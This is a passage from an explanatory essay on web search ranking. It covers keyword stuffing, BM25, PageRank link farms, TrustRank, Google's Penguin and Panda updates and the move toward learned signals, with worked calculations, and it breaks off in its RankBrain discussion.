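# Whether learned neural ranking models resist gaming better than hand-crafted signals

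## How search engines score pages and why authors write to the score

A web search engine takes a short text, the query, and returns a ranked list of web pages. Google, the largest, handled nearly 90% of search queries in the United States in 2020, against about 6% for Microsoft's Bing in second place, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in an antitrust case against Google. A common query matches far more pages than anyone will open, so people who publish pages care how the ranking works. Some of them write to suit the ranking method rather than the reader, and engineers keep changing the method in response.

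In the early years of web search, engineers wrote the scoring method as formulas that counted the query's words on a page and the links leading to it, then combined the counts. From 2015 on, Google added components learned from data, which now include language models of the kind used in chatbots. These models may be harder to fool than a word count, or people may be able to fool them just as well in ways that are harder to notice.

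### The path of a query

The antitrust case is one of the fullest public sources on how a commercial search engine works, because Google's engineers had to explain theirs under oath. In the example this section follows, from Google's blog post *How AI powers great search results*, someone types "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy" to find out whether they may collect another person's prescription.

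A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. A program called a crawler downloads pages from a list of known sites, then keeps following links to find more. Google's crawler finds trillions of pages, many of them duplicates or spam. Google uses software to score them and tries to keep the worthless ones out of its index, the database of hundreds of billions of pages that supplies its search results. At this stage it also analyses each page's text, title and written descriptions of images, according to *how search works*, Google's guide for site owners.

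The search engine first corrects the query's spelling, adds synonyms and marks words that belong together. A retrieval step then pulls tens of thousands of candidate pages from the index. For the pharmacy query, these might include a pharmacists' page on who may pick up a prescription, a page on how to get a prescription filled, and a shop selling cold remedies.

The engine orders the candidates using signals, which are numbers that software computes for a page, or for a page and a query together. Some are simple counts, such as how many people clicked on this page after typing this query. Google combines these raw signals into "top-level" ones, as its engineer Pandu Nayak explained in notes that the US Department of Justice released as *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). The judge in the antitrust case compared the arrangement to a pyramid, with a top-level signal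 as the capstone and layers of smaller signals underneath. His second ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), names three kinds of top-level signal: measures of a page's quality, measures of its popularity, and signals such as RankEmbed that come from deep-learning models, which find complex patterns in large amounts of data. Google computes the page's final score from the top-level signals.

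Google ranks pages in stages. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* quotes testimony in which Nayak described one set of signals that cuts tens of thousands of candidates to several hundred, and a later phase that ranks the remaining pages with the help of machine learning. About ten pages reach the top of the list. A page that fails an early cut is never scored by the later models, so an author who hopes to exploit one of those models has to satisfy the earlier signals first.

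The choice of signals can change which results a searcher gets. Google writes that its systems used to give little weight to the word "for" in the pharmacy query, and mostly returned pages about how to fill a prescription. That changed in 2019, when it began using BERT, a language model that takes account of how words in a sequence relate to each other.

Until recently, a search ended with a list of links. Since 2024, Google has placed an "AI Overview" above the list for some queries. A large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, writes this summary from the pages the search returned. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot can also query a search engine and base their replies on the results, which engineers call grounding. A Microsoft witness told the US District Court for the District of Columbia that such products treat search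 results as fact. Content from a page that gamed the ranking can therefore appear in an answer, and the reader may never see the page itself. To ground its own Gemini models, Google uses FastSearch, a quicker search that builds on RankEmbed signals and retrieves fewer pages, with somewhat lower-quality results. Answers from those models probably rely more on learned signals than the list of links does.

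### Why engines rank by proxies

Relevance is how well a page serves the need behind a query, as a careful human would judge it. Software can't measure this directly because the need is in the searcher's head, and different people may type the same few words for different reasons. Google gives the example of "bicycle repair shops", which calls for different results in Paris and Hong Kong.

Search engines score pages using a relevance proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for relevance, such as a word count, a link score or a model's output. A careful human could judge relevance by reading the page, and Google has human raters who do this, but they can cover only a sample. Google receives billions of queries a day, 15% of which it says it has never seen before, and holds hundreds of billions of pages.

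Google records what people click and how quickly they come back to the results page. A quick return suggests disappointment. Clicks seem like the most direct proxy because they come from searchers, but people click before they have read the page. They choose based on its title and a few lines of text, and the page's author has a good deal of influence over both.

Revenue is an even weaker proxy for relevance. In a 2020 experiment, Google made its search results worse by one point on an internal quality score for about three months. Nayak estimated that removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Yet the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the decline in quality came with a fall of only 0.66% to 0.99% in global search revenue, so the decline would have been hard to detect from revenue alone. The internal score comes from comparisons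 by human raters, so it too is a proxy, though surely a much closer one.

A learned ranking model still relies on a proxy for a page's quality. Google trains RankEmbed on logs of past searches and on raters' scores, so at best the model predicts how similar searchers and raters would respond to a page. That prediction may be a far better proxy than a word count, but an author can still try to raise it without improving the page.

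### What happens when a proxy decides traffic

Authors have a large incentive to raise their pages' scores. Jonathan Baker, an economist who testified for the states suing Google, calculated that specialized sites, such as those for travel or shopping, get between 33% and 88% of their online traffic through general search engines, depending on the field. His figures combine unpaid links with advertisements and exclude visits through mobile apps. Home Depot, the American hardware chain, spends hundreds of millions of dollars on Google advertisements, while an unpaid link near the top of the results brings visitors without paying Google for them.

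The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In search, a proxy for relevance may be accurate on pages whose authors never thought about the proxy, and become less accurate as authors begin to write for it.

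Google gives a small example in its guide to its ranking systems. It treats the words in a site's address as some evidence of what the site is about, so someone might register an address containing "best-places-to-eat-lunch" in the hope that the words alone will raise the site's ranking. Google has a separate system to avoid giving such addresses too much credit. None of this helps searchers, and it leaves Google with weaker evidence and another system to maintain.

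### Gaming and legitimate optimization

Plenty of what authors do with ranking in mind is harmless or even useful. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the trade of raising pages' rank, and Google (2022), in its advice to people who make web content, calls SEO helpful when it is applied to content meant for readers. Gaming is a narrower term for changing a page, or things around it such as links from other sites, to raise its rank without making it more relevant.

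Suppose the owner of the pharmacists' page on collecting prescriptions changes its title from "Information sheet 14" to "Collecting a prescription for someone else". Google's software analyses titles, so the page may well rank higher, and people scanning the results can now tell what it offers. The change is legitimate optimization because it helps readers, even if the owner was thinking only of the ranking.

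Stuffing a page with query words does nothing for readers. Google's spam policies include a sample paragraph that repeats "unlimited app store credit", or a near copy of it, in each of its four sentences. Danny Sullivan, Google's liaison to the search industry, said the rule depends on how the words read and sets no limit on repeats, as Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Keyword Stuffing Isn't About The Number Of Times A Word Is Repeated* (2023). Even for keyword stuffing, about the plainest case of gaming, a simple count does not capture a test that human readers apply easily.

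A competent but empty article is much harder to deal with than the repeated phrase, because there is no one feature to point to. Imagine an article written for the query "when does the next season start", about a television series with no announced date, that spends nine hundred fluent words on the plot so far, the cast and the hopes of the fans. It is on topic, the grammar is good and every sentence is true, but the line "no date yet" would have served the reader better. This is gaming under the definition above, because the author added the rest only because longer articles seemed to rank well.

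Google distinguishes spam from legitimate content by its purpose. Its policy on "scaled content abuse" covers producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, whether a person or a machine writes them. Its definition of spam now also includes attempts to manipulate AI-written answers in search. Software cannot observe purpose or relevance, so it has to estimate both from the page and its surroundings. Authors can therefore write to the spam check as well as to the ranking, and an engine cannot first remove the gaming and then measure relevance on what remains.

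### Two answers about learned signals

A hand-crafted signal has a formula that engineers chose and can read, even if they fitted some of its constants to data. A learned signal comes from a trained model, which computes it from features nobody listed in advance. PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the links to it, is hand-crafted. RankBrain, which Google introduced in 2015 to relate words to concepts, is learned. Google lists both among the systems it uses. Hand-crafted signals remain the "vast majority" by number, according to the Google engineer HJ Kim in 2025 interview notes released by the US Department of Justice.

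Learned ranking models may leave authors less to exploit because they respond to what a text means. Google's description of its own history supports the premise that they respond to meaning. Its early systems looked only for matching words, so a search for "pziza" would find only pages with the same misspelling. RankBrain can connect a clumsy question about the consumer at the top of a food chain with the term "apex predator". If a page can rank without containing the query's words, adding more of them should gain the author little, and the easiest way left to score well may be to write a page that answers the question. But Google's examples only show models handling odd queries better, so they don't establish how the models handle pages written to score well with them.

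The opposing view is that engines using learned models have exchanged a few known weaknesses for many unknown ones. Anyone who looks at a word-count formula, including the engineer who has to repair it, can see how to abuse it. Nobody can list every feature that a large trained model rewards, so nobody can check the full list for features rewarded by mistake. Some remarks by Google's engineers lend some support to this view. Nayak testified to the US District Court for the District of Columbia that deep-learning systems are "much harder to understand", and that Google has not turned its ranking over to them. Kim said signals are crafted by hand so that if anything breaks, "Google knows what to fix". Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* reports that he also said complex machine-learning systems are harder to diagnose and repair. But both men were talking about control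 and maintenance, and a model that is hard to repair could still be very hard to fool.

Google's experience is hard to use as evidence for either side because the company keeps so much of its ranking secret. In 2025 a court ordered it to share some index data with competitors, including the spam score of each page. Google has argued on appeal that this would let spammers reverse engineer some of its algorithms, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*. If Google is right, secrecy is part of what protects its results, and it protects hand-crafted and learned signals alike. A learned signal inside Google might resist gaming because it is robust, or only because outsiders haven't examined it closely. Researchers who attack open models in a laboratory can distinguish between these explanations, but they test single models without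 the hundreds of other systems that Google runs alongside its own.

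## How keyword stuffing and link schemes exploited hand-crafted signals

Researchers published the main formulas behind early web search, so anyone can calculate what an author gained by tailoring a page to them. These calculations show which weaknesses were inherent in the formulas and why the fixes took the form they did, but not how much weight a commercial engine gave to each formula.

### Counting words

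The simplest way to score a page for a query is to count the query's words on it. Early engines used versions of TF-IDF, the product of two numbers. Term frequency (TF) is the share of the page's words that match a given query word. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words that few pages contain, so "pharmacy" counts for more than "the". *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a mid-2000s catalogue of gaming techniques by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, describes a 30-word page in which "apple" appears six times, which makes its TF 0.2. Four of the collection's 40 pages contain the word, so its IDF is 10 and the page scores 2.

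A page's author has little influence over IDF, which depends on everyone else's pages, but has complete control over TF. Adding six more copies of "apple" raises the score to about 3.3 but gives the reader no new information. If the engine uses a word's raw count instead of its share of the page's text, fifty copies score fifty times as much as one.

Ranking pages by the share of their words that match the query causes a different problem, because it favors very short pages. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which describes the first version of Google, Brin and Page report that a major search engine answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only "Bill Clinton Sucks" and a picture. Two of the page's three words match the query, a higher share than any full biography could reach.

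### What BM25 repaired and what it left open

BM25 is a hand-crafted formula that deals with both problems. Google's traditional ranking was in the style of BM25, according to the notes of the call with Pandu Nayak that the US Department of Justice released. In the form given in *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (2025), the score of a page $D$ for a query $Q$ is

$$\sum_{t \in Q} IDF(t) \cdot \frac{TF(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{TF(t,D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{len(D)}{avglen}\right)}$$

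The sum runs over the words $t$ of the query. $TF(t,D)$ is now the plain number of times the word appears on the page, $len(D)$ is the page's length and $avglen$ is the average page length in the collection. Engineers choose the constants $k_1$, which sets how quickly repeats lose value, and $b$, which sets how much length matters. Values of $k_1$ from 1.2 to 2 and of $b$ from 0.5 to 0.8 usually work well.

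The bracket equals 1 on a page of average length, whatever $b$ is, so with $k_1 = 1.2$ the fraction is $2.2 \times TF/(TF + 1.2)$. A word that appears once gets $2.2/2.2 = 1$, and a word that appears fifty times gets $110/51.2$, or about 2.15.

| Times the word appears | Raw count, relative to one use | BM25 term score, relative to one use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.77 |
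| 10 | 10 | 1.96 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.15 |

Repeating a term cannot raise its score above 2.2. The first version of Google had a similar limit. Brin and Page write that its weights increase in proportion to a word's count at first but "quickly taper off".

Length normalization, the part of the formula that contains $b$, offers limited protection against stuffing. If a 1,000-word page of average length gains 1,000 copies of one word, that word still scores almost 2.2 with $b = 0.75$. The page's other words lose more, and the score of a word that appears once drops from 1 to about 0.71. Stuffing therefore hurts a page that also has to rank for other words, but has almost no downside for a page made for the stuffed word alone. Short pages also keep some of their old advantage. On a page a tenth of the average length, three uses of a word score about 1.95, nearly as much as ten uses on an average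 page.

The bigger weakness is that the limit applies to each word separately. If the five words of a query are equally rare, a page that contains each of them once gets five units, while a page that repeats one of them forever gets at most 2.2. Rare words add even more to the score, because BM25 usually computes IDF as roughly the logarithm of the number of pages without the word divided by the number with it. In a collection of a million pages, a word found on 100,000 of them has an IDF of about 2.2, and a word found on ten has an IDF of about 11.5. One mention of the rare word therefore adds more than twice as much to the score as any number of repeats of the common one. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe spammers who copied whole dictionaries into their pages, and explain that this "dumping" works best for obscure words because few other pages compete for them.

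BM25 also scores each page separately, so it doesn't limit how many pages one author can make. An author could build a short page for every query and put the query's words in the text, title and address. *Web Spam Taxonomy* lists site names such as "buy-canon-rebel-20d-lens-case.camerasx.com". The owner of a single domain could create as many such names as they liked by setting up a server that answered to any name within the domain. When the two researchers searched a major engine for "Kaiser pharmacy", the second result came from a site that repeated a few lines of dictionary definitions over thousands of pages, each linking to dozens more.

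Search engines added filters for plain repetition, and spammers responded by scattering the repeated words through text copied from elsewhere. One sample in the taxonomy begins "Remember not only airfare to say the right plane tickets thing". Any reader can see this is nonsense, but BM25 ignores word order, so the sentence scores as well as a sensible one with the same words.

### Text for the crawler alone

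Keyword stuffing tends to put visitors off, so page authors hid it. They wrote white text on a white background or filled the "keywords" tag, code meant to describe the page to software. Pornography sites used thousands of invisible words to appear in unrelated searches. By the late 1990s, Brin and Page had concluded that descriptive tags had largely failed in web search because authors abused any text that visitors could not see.

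Search engines responded by checking whether a visitor could see the text and by giving the tags little or no weight. The visibility check works only if it processes the page as a browser does. Page authors moved the colour settings into a separate style file or used a script to hide the text. They also made links out of transparent images one pixel wide. Some redirected visitors to a different page as soon as the stuffed one loaded. Engines could easily find the standard redirect instruction in the page's code, so page authors put the redirect in a script, which crawlers of that period did not run.

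Some site owners went further and used cloaking, in which the server recognised a search engine's crawler and sent it a different page from the one people saw. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggest that the crawler could identify itself as an ordinary browser. That would fool a server that relied on the visitor's stated name, but not one that also checked the visitor's network address against a list of those used by search engines, as some did.

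### PageRank and the link farm

Everything up to this point depends on text that the author writes. Links looked like better evidence because other people make them. PageRank, the formula that Brin and Page built Google around, treats each link as a recommendation. In the notation that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, use, the score of page $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{1-c}{N} + c \sum_{j \to i} \frac{p_j}{out(j)}$$

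Here $N$ is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page $j$ that links to page $i$, and $out(j)$ is the number of links on page $j$. A page's score is the share of time that someone clicking at random would spend on it. With probability $c$, usually 0.85, this person follows a random link from the current page, and otherwise they jump to a page chosen at random from the whole web. A page nobody links to is reached only by random jumps, so its score is $0.15/N$. If every page links somewhere, the average score is $1/N$.

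The weakness is in the first term. Every page gets $0.15/N$ just for existing, including pages that an author made yesterday, and it can pass most of this on through its links. Suppose an author owns a target page and $k$ supporting pages. Each supporting page links only to the target, the target links back to all of them, and nobody outside links to any of them. Each supporting page then has the score

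$$s = \frac{1-c}{N} + \frac{c\,p}{k}$$

where $p$ is the score of the target. The target collects from all $k$ pages, so

$$p = \frac{1-c}{N} + c\,k\,s$$

Substituting for $s$ gives $p = (1-c)(1+ck)/N + c^2p$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1+ck}{(1+c)N}$$

With 1,000 supporting pages and $c = 0.85$, the target's score is $851/(1.85N)$, or about $460/N$. This is roughly 3,000 times the score of a page with no incoming links, even though only the target's owner has linked to the target.

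The links back to the supporting pages account for much of the gain. Without them the target would score about $128/N$, because whatever it received would leave the farm at the next jump. With them, the score goes round again. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that this arrangement is the best possible for a farm of a given size: all the supporting pages link to the target and nowhere else, and the target links only to supporting pages. (Linking back to one of them works as well as linking back to all.)

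The farm's links only redistribute score. Its 1,001 pages hold a total of $1{,}001/N$, exactly their proportional share of the web's score, and the links move it to the page the owner chooses. Two owners can concentrate score further by working together. If each has 1,000 supporting pages, and they remove the links back to those pages and link their two targets to each other, each target rises from $460/N$ to $851/N$. The supporting pages drop to the minimum score, which doesn't matter to the owners because those pages weren't meant for visitors.

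The formula also shows how much outside links are worth. If an established page passes a score of $10/N$ to the target, the target gains as much as it would from about 67 more supporting pages. This explains why spammers worked so hard to place links on other people's sites. They posted comments on blogs, submitted their pages to web directories with careless editors, and bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. They also built what the researchers call honey pots, which are pages that combine useful content, such as copies of Unix manuals, with hidden links to the page they wanted to promote. People who linked to the manuals unknowingly raised the other page's score.

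These results concern the PageRank formula, which Google never used alone. But the two researchers write that all the techniques they analyse were already in wide use, and evidence from AltaVista, a commercial search engine of the time, suggests the techniques worked.

### TrustRank

Engineers could look for link farms because the most effective ones have a recognisable shape. Large farms built by software often have thousands of pages with the same number of links, which is rare elsewhere. Allied target pages hold several times the score that their supporters pass to them, up to a factor of about $1/(1-c)$, or 6.7. Both patterns follow from the mathematics that makes farms effective. An owner could evade these checks by making the farm less regular, at the expense of some of its score. Later researchers worked out the best farm for an owner who also wants to disguise it. The checks also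 caught innocent groups, such as bloggers who often link to one another.

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposes a way to remove the starting score that link farms depend on. It keeps the PageRank equation but sends the random jumps only to a small set of sites that a person has checked by hand, so even a thousand new pages start with no trust to pass on. Trust spreads from the checked sites along links, shrinking with each step and dividing among the links on a page. The method assumes that people who make good pages rarely link to bad ones.

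Gyöngyi and colleagues tested this on AltaVista's complete index from August 2003, which they grouped into 31 million sites. They checked 1,250 sites by hand and kept 178 as seeds, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, a government department or a company. For the test, they ranked all sites by PageRank, divided them into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each. They could classify 748 of these 1,000 sites, of which 135 were spam.

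Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam. That group held only 665 of the 31 million sites, so some spammers had gotten their sites very high PageRank scores. When the researchers sorted the same sites by TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell seven groups on average.

This is a large improvement, measured on real data from a commercial engine, but the test had two limits. One researcher did all the classifying himself after watching experts at work, and the researchers acknowledge the risk of bias. More importantly for the question of gaming, the spam in the index came from people trying to beat PageRank and similar formulas. Nobody yet had a reason to try to beat TrustRank, so the test couldn't show how well it would work once they did.

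The equation suggests what spammers would try. Without the random jumps, an isolated farm receives no trust, and a target page depends entirely on trust from outside, so one link from a trusted site can matter a great deal. In the paper's seven-page example, a bad page gets a trust score of 0.13, above the 0.12 of one of the good pages, because a single good page links to it. Spammers can get such links by posting comments on respectable message boards or by setting up honey pots. Building a farm still helps too. A target that exchanges links with just one supporting page keeps about 3.6 times as much of the trust it receives, for the same reason as before.

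Spam interfered even with the researchers' choice of seeds. They looked for sites whose links led to many others, but the top of the list was full of copies of the Open Directory, a large human-edited catalogue of the web. Site owners had copied it partly as honey pots and partly to do well on a different link formula that gave credit for linking to important pages. The researchers had to discard every candidate missing from the major directories, which cut 25,000 sites to about 7,900.

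Brin and Page had mentioned the main idea years earlier, noting that sending the random jumps to a chosen page or group of pages could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system. It seems only to have made this harder. It also hurts honest authors. More than a third of the sites in AltaVista's index had no links from other sites, so unless they were seeds they got no trust, however good they were.

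### Anchor text, paid links and Penguin

The first version of Google used links to score pages, and it also credited a link's clickable text, called anchor text, to the page the link pointed to. Brin and Page argued that other people often describe a page better than its author does. In their test, the top result for "bill clinton" was the White House home page, which their crawler had never downloaded, so Google matched it to the query using the words in other sites' links.

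The argument depends on the other people being independent of the page's owner. A spammer with a link farm can repeat any anchor text a thousand times, and one with a blog account can post it on somebody else's site. The taxonomy gives the example of a comment that begins "Nice story" and then mentions the writer's Las Vegas casino trip, with "Las Vegas casino" linking to a gambling site. The link adds to the gambling site's score and its anchor text describes the site, yet a busy blogger may not notice the problem. Bloggers responded by sharing lists of the domain names that appeared in such comments, but a spammer can evade a list by registering a new domain.

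Bought links are harder to detect. A paid link on a reputable site passes on the same score, trust and anchor text as one the site's owner gave freely, and none of the three formulas depends on why a link exists. *Link Spam Alliances* already describes farm owners who sold their services to clients.

Google's main response was Penguin, a ranking change it announced in April 2012. Penguin lowered sites that broke Google's guidelines, especially by artificially increasing the number of links to their pages, and it affected about 3.1% of queries in English. PageRank adds up what links contribute, so a bad link was at worst worthless until Penguin made it possible for a suspicious set of links to count against a site. Site owners who had bought links in bulk now had a reason to get rid of them, and those who kept buying had a reason to make the links look natural, with varied wording and fewer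 obvious patterns. In principle, a penalty also lets someone harm a competitor by pointing bad links at its site.

Google's announcement *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) opens by praising authors who research which words people search for and use those words on the page. This is good advice for a pharmacy owner, but content farms chose their subjects in much the same way.

### Content farms and Panda

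A content farm is a business that publishes large numbers of cheap articles, often by freelancers, to match popular searches and earn advertising money. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gives eHow, a site of how-to articles, as an example. A few hundred words on the subject of a query will contain the query's words a few times each, which is about where BM25's curve flattens out, so the articles didn't need hidden text or repeated phrases.

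Spam pages also scored well on links. In notes from the US Department of Justice, Nayak explained that Google's Anchor signal measured a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. He described large websites full of useless content that advertisers had created to appear in search results, and said that Google's engineers had to develop new signals in response.

Panda, which Google launched in February 2011, was the best known of these changes. Google said in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that the change would lower the rankings of sites that add little value for users or copy content from elsewhere, and that it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Panda judged sites, which addressed the gap BM25 leaves by scoring each page on its own. An author who published thousands of thin articles could no longer assume that adding another would not harm the rest.

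Two months later, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and began using data on which sites people had blocked from their results. The new signals affected about 2% of queries in the United States. Google used the blocking data only in "some high-confidence situations". It didn't explain the restriction, but rivals could also have blocked a site to push it down.

Google's figures measure how many queries changed, not how often the change was an improvement, and Google published no equivalent of the AltaVista test. In the months after the launch, people complained that sites that copied articles now ranked above the sites they had copied from, and Google publicly asked for examples to help it detect them. Panda was meant to punish copying, among other things, so it evidently missed some copies or failed to identify the original. Still, Panda hurt some of the sites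 that had depended on search traffic. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam at the time, said in 2016 that the change had cost Google enough revenue through some of its partners that it had to disclose the loss.

### The price of each exploit

Each of these repairs left page authors with another signal to manipulate. BM25 limited the value of repeating a word, so they used more words and more pages. PageRank rewarded links, so they made pages that linked to each other. TrustRank would have made those pages worthless on their own and raised the value of a link from a respected site, which page authors could buy or get by trickery. In every case, engineers and page authors who knew the formula could predict the next tactic equally well.

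The repairs still made gaming harder. Repeating a word is free, but domain names and hosting for a thousand supporting pages cost money, though by the mid-2000s falling prices had made large farms common. A link from a university has to come from someone at the university. There are no good figures on how much gaming this prevented. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina collected three estimates of spam from 2002 and 2003: 6.9% of pages, 8.1% of pages and 18% of sites. These do not establish a rising trend, because the last figure comes from the AltaVista sample, which deliberately included far more high-ranking sites than a random draw would.

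Readable formulas are easier to repair, as Kim said, and Google's engineers have long had tools for inspecting them. The first Google had a debugging mode that displayed all the numbers behind a result, and Nayak showed a modern equivalent during his call, with a score for each top-level signal. He explained that Google designs its signals to affect ranking monotonically, meaning always in the same direction. An author's effort to raise a favourable signal is therefore never counterproductive unless another signal detects it. According to the same notes, Google drops signals whose value declines as the web changes.

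Panda and Penguin were harder to inspect than the older formulas. Google announced which kinds of site it wanted to rank lower but not how it recognised them. Page authors could no longer calculate the effect of a change in advance, as they could with BM25 or PageRank, so they had to alter their pages, wait for the rankings to move and guess at the cause.

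## What makes a signal learned rather than hand-crafted

A signal is learned to the extent that data, rather than people, determined how it works. Most modern signals have some of both, so the distinction is one of degree. At one end, engineers write a formula and use data to set a constant or two. At the other, they choose a training method, and the data determines what the signal responds to. Google kept the formulas behind Panda and Penguin secret, but secrecy doesn't make a signal learned, because an engineer can write a secret formula by hand and understand every part of it.

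The pharmacy query, "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", can serve as a test case, with two passages of 20 words each. The friend passage answers the question:

> A friend or relative may pick up your prescription from the pharmacy if they know your full name and address.

The counter passage covers a different subject in words closer to the query's:

> To get medicine from a pharmacy, hand your prescription over at the counter and wait while staff prepare the medicine.

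A careful human would rank the friend passage higher. The scores in this example are made up to show the arithmetic. The facts about real signals come mostly from Google and describe its live search engine.

### Formulas with fitted constants

Suppose "medicine" and "pharmacy" each have an IDF of 4, and "can", "you", "get" and "for" have IDFs close to zero because they are so common. Neither passage contains "someone". If both passages are of average length and $k_1$ is 1.2, BM25 gives the friend passage 4 points for its one use of "pharmacy". The counter passage gets the same 4 points, plus 5.5 for using "medicine" twice, for a total of 9.5.

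Even if engineers fit $k_1$ and $b$ to thousands of graded results, BM25 would still rank the counter passage above the friend passage, because the counter passage is the same length and matches everything the friend passage does and more. No choice of constants can make BM25 treat "friend or relative" as a match for "someone", so it stays hand-crafted even after tuning.

Google's engineers fit curves as well as constants. In the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim explained that they look at data, take a sigmoid or some other function, and work out what threshold to use. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

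$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(x-m)}}$$

The output is 0.5 when the input equals the midpoint $m$, and $a$ sets how steep the curve is. With $m = 6$ and $a = 0.5$, the BM25 scores of 4 and 9.5 become 0.27 and 0.85. The counter passage still ranks higher, because a curve that only rises cannot change the order of two pages. An engineer can pick the midpoint by eye, but for most signals Google runs a regression, which finds the values that best fit data such as page content, clicks or raters' labels. Kim counted these signals as hand-crafted because engineers can analyse and adjust them.

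Navboost, one of Google's older signals, consists almost entirely of data but involves very little learning. It records which results people clicked for each query over the past 13 months, with separate counts for different places and for phones and desktop computers. A witness in the antitrust case called it "just a giant table", according to the 2025 ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia. In an example from a 2014 Google newsletter, people who searched for "Norton Pub" on a computer wanted a publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub. The separate click counts captured this difference, so nobody had to write a rule for it.

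If 300 people who typed the pharmacy query had clicked on the friend passage's page and 120 on the other, Navboost would correctly rank the friend passage's page higher. It wouldn't help with the query "can my sister collect my tablets" if nobody had typed that before. Navboost also depends on the rest of the engine, because people can only click on results they see. If BM25 had ranked the friend passage too low for people to see, its page wouldn't have received those 300 clicks.

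### Learning from pairs

A trained ranking model has to apply what it learns from some queries to others that may be new. Its training data consists of results that people have marked, deliberately or not, as better or worse. Google's roughly 16,000 human raters supply some of this data, and searchers supply far more through their clicks.

*How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* quotes a Google presentation that compares about a million ratings with about 100 billion clicks. The clicks showed, for example, that pages with "dvm" (doctor of veterinary medicine) in the title ranked too low for queries beginning with "dr". Google's set of 15,000 rated queries contained a couple of relevant examples, while the click data contained about a million. A model trained on the clicks can learn this association without anyone having noticed it, whereas an engineer would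 have to think of the rule before writing it.

A standard way to train on such data is the pairwise loss. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model currently is, and training consists of changing the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the loss smaller. If $s$ is the score the model gives to a passage for a query, the pairwise loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(\text{better}) - s(\text{worse})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

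The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before, with its midpoint at zero. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the model ordered the pair correctly.

Suppose a rater marks the friend passage as better, but an untrained model scores it 0 and the counter passage 1. The difference is −1, $\sigma$ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The training software calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps, on this pair and millions of others, the friend passage might lead by 2 points, which gives a $\sigma$ of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Training pushes the two scores apart with strength $1 - \sigma$, which has now fallen from 0.73 to 0.12. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect on it.

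Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. More importantly for gaming, the formula contains nothing about why one passage is better. Any property that separates the better passages from the worse ones in the training data will lower the loss, whether that property is an answer to the question or just a certain style of writing. (Developers use the same loss to train reward models, which score the output of chatbots.)

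The labels can also be misleading. According to the US Department of Justice, Nayak recalled in his January 2025 call an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. For a query such as "currency conversion", the top link might be no better than the next one, but it got more clicks because it was on top. Using the signal would have reinforced the existing order, so a Google engineer built a version that adjusted for position.

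LambdaMART, a ranking method from Microsoft, applies this kind of training to features that engineers have listed, such as a page's BM25 score, PageRank and click count. It builds hundreds of small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. One tree might subtract 0.3 from the score of any page with a BM25 score above 9 and fewer than 200 clicks. Each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones, with extra weight on pairs of pages whose order matters most to the top of the list.

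LambdaMART could get the pharmacy example right. The friend passage has a lower BM25 score but more clicks, and the trees may have learned that clicks are the better guide. But the model never receives the words "friend or relative", and two pages with identical feature values get the same score, whatever their text. To game the model, an author must still change the value of a feature on the engineers' list, though it may be hard to work out which one, or in which direction. LambdaMART belongs near the middle of the scale because people choose its features and data determines how they combine.

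### RankBrain and word vectors

For roughly its first decade and a half, Google mostly wrote its ranking functions by hand so that its engineers would understand them in detail. Nayak described this in court in October 2023 as "a deeply philosophical position", according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023). Engineers sometimes used data to set a function's parameters, and they used decision trees for some purposes before 2015, the year Google launched RankBrain.

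RankBrain is a neural network, a large function built from many simple calculations whose parameters come from training. It takes numbers as input, so engineers first have to convert words into numbers. Nayak explained this conversion with word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013. It assigns each word a vector, a list of perhaps 128 or 256 numbers that marks a point in space. Software works out these positions by checking which words occur near each other in a large collection of text, so "porpoise" ends up close to "dolphin", a little farther from "SeaWorld" and far from "Paris". Nobody decides what each number should mean, and Nayak told the court that people could not make such a mapping by hand.

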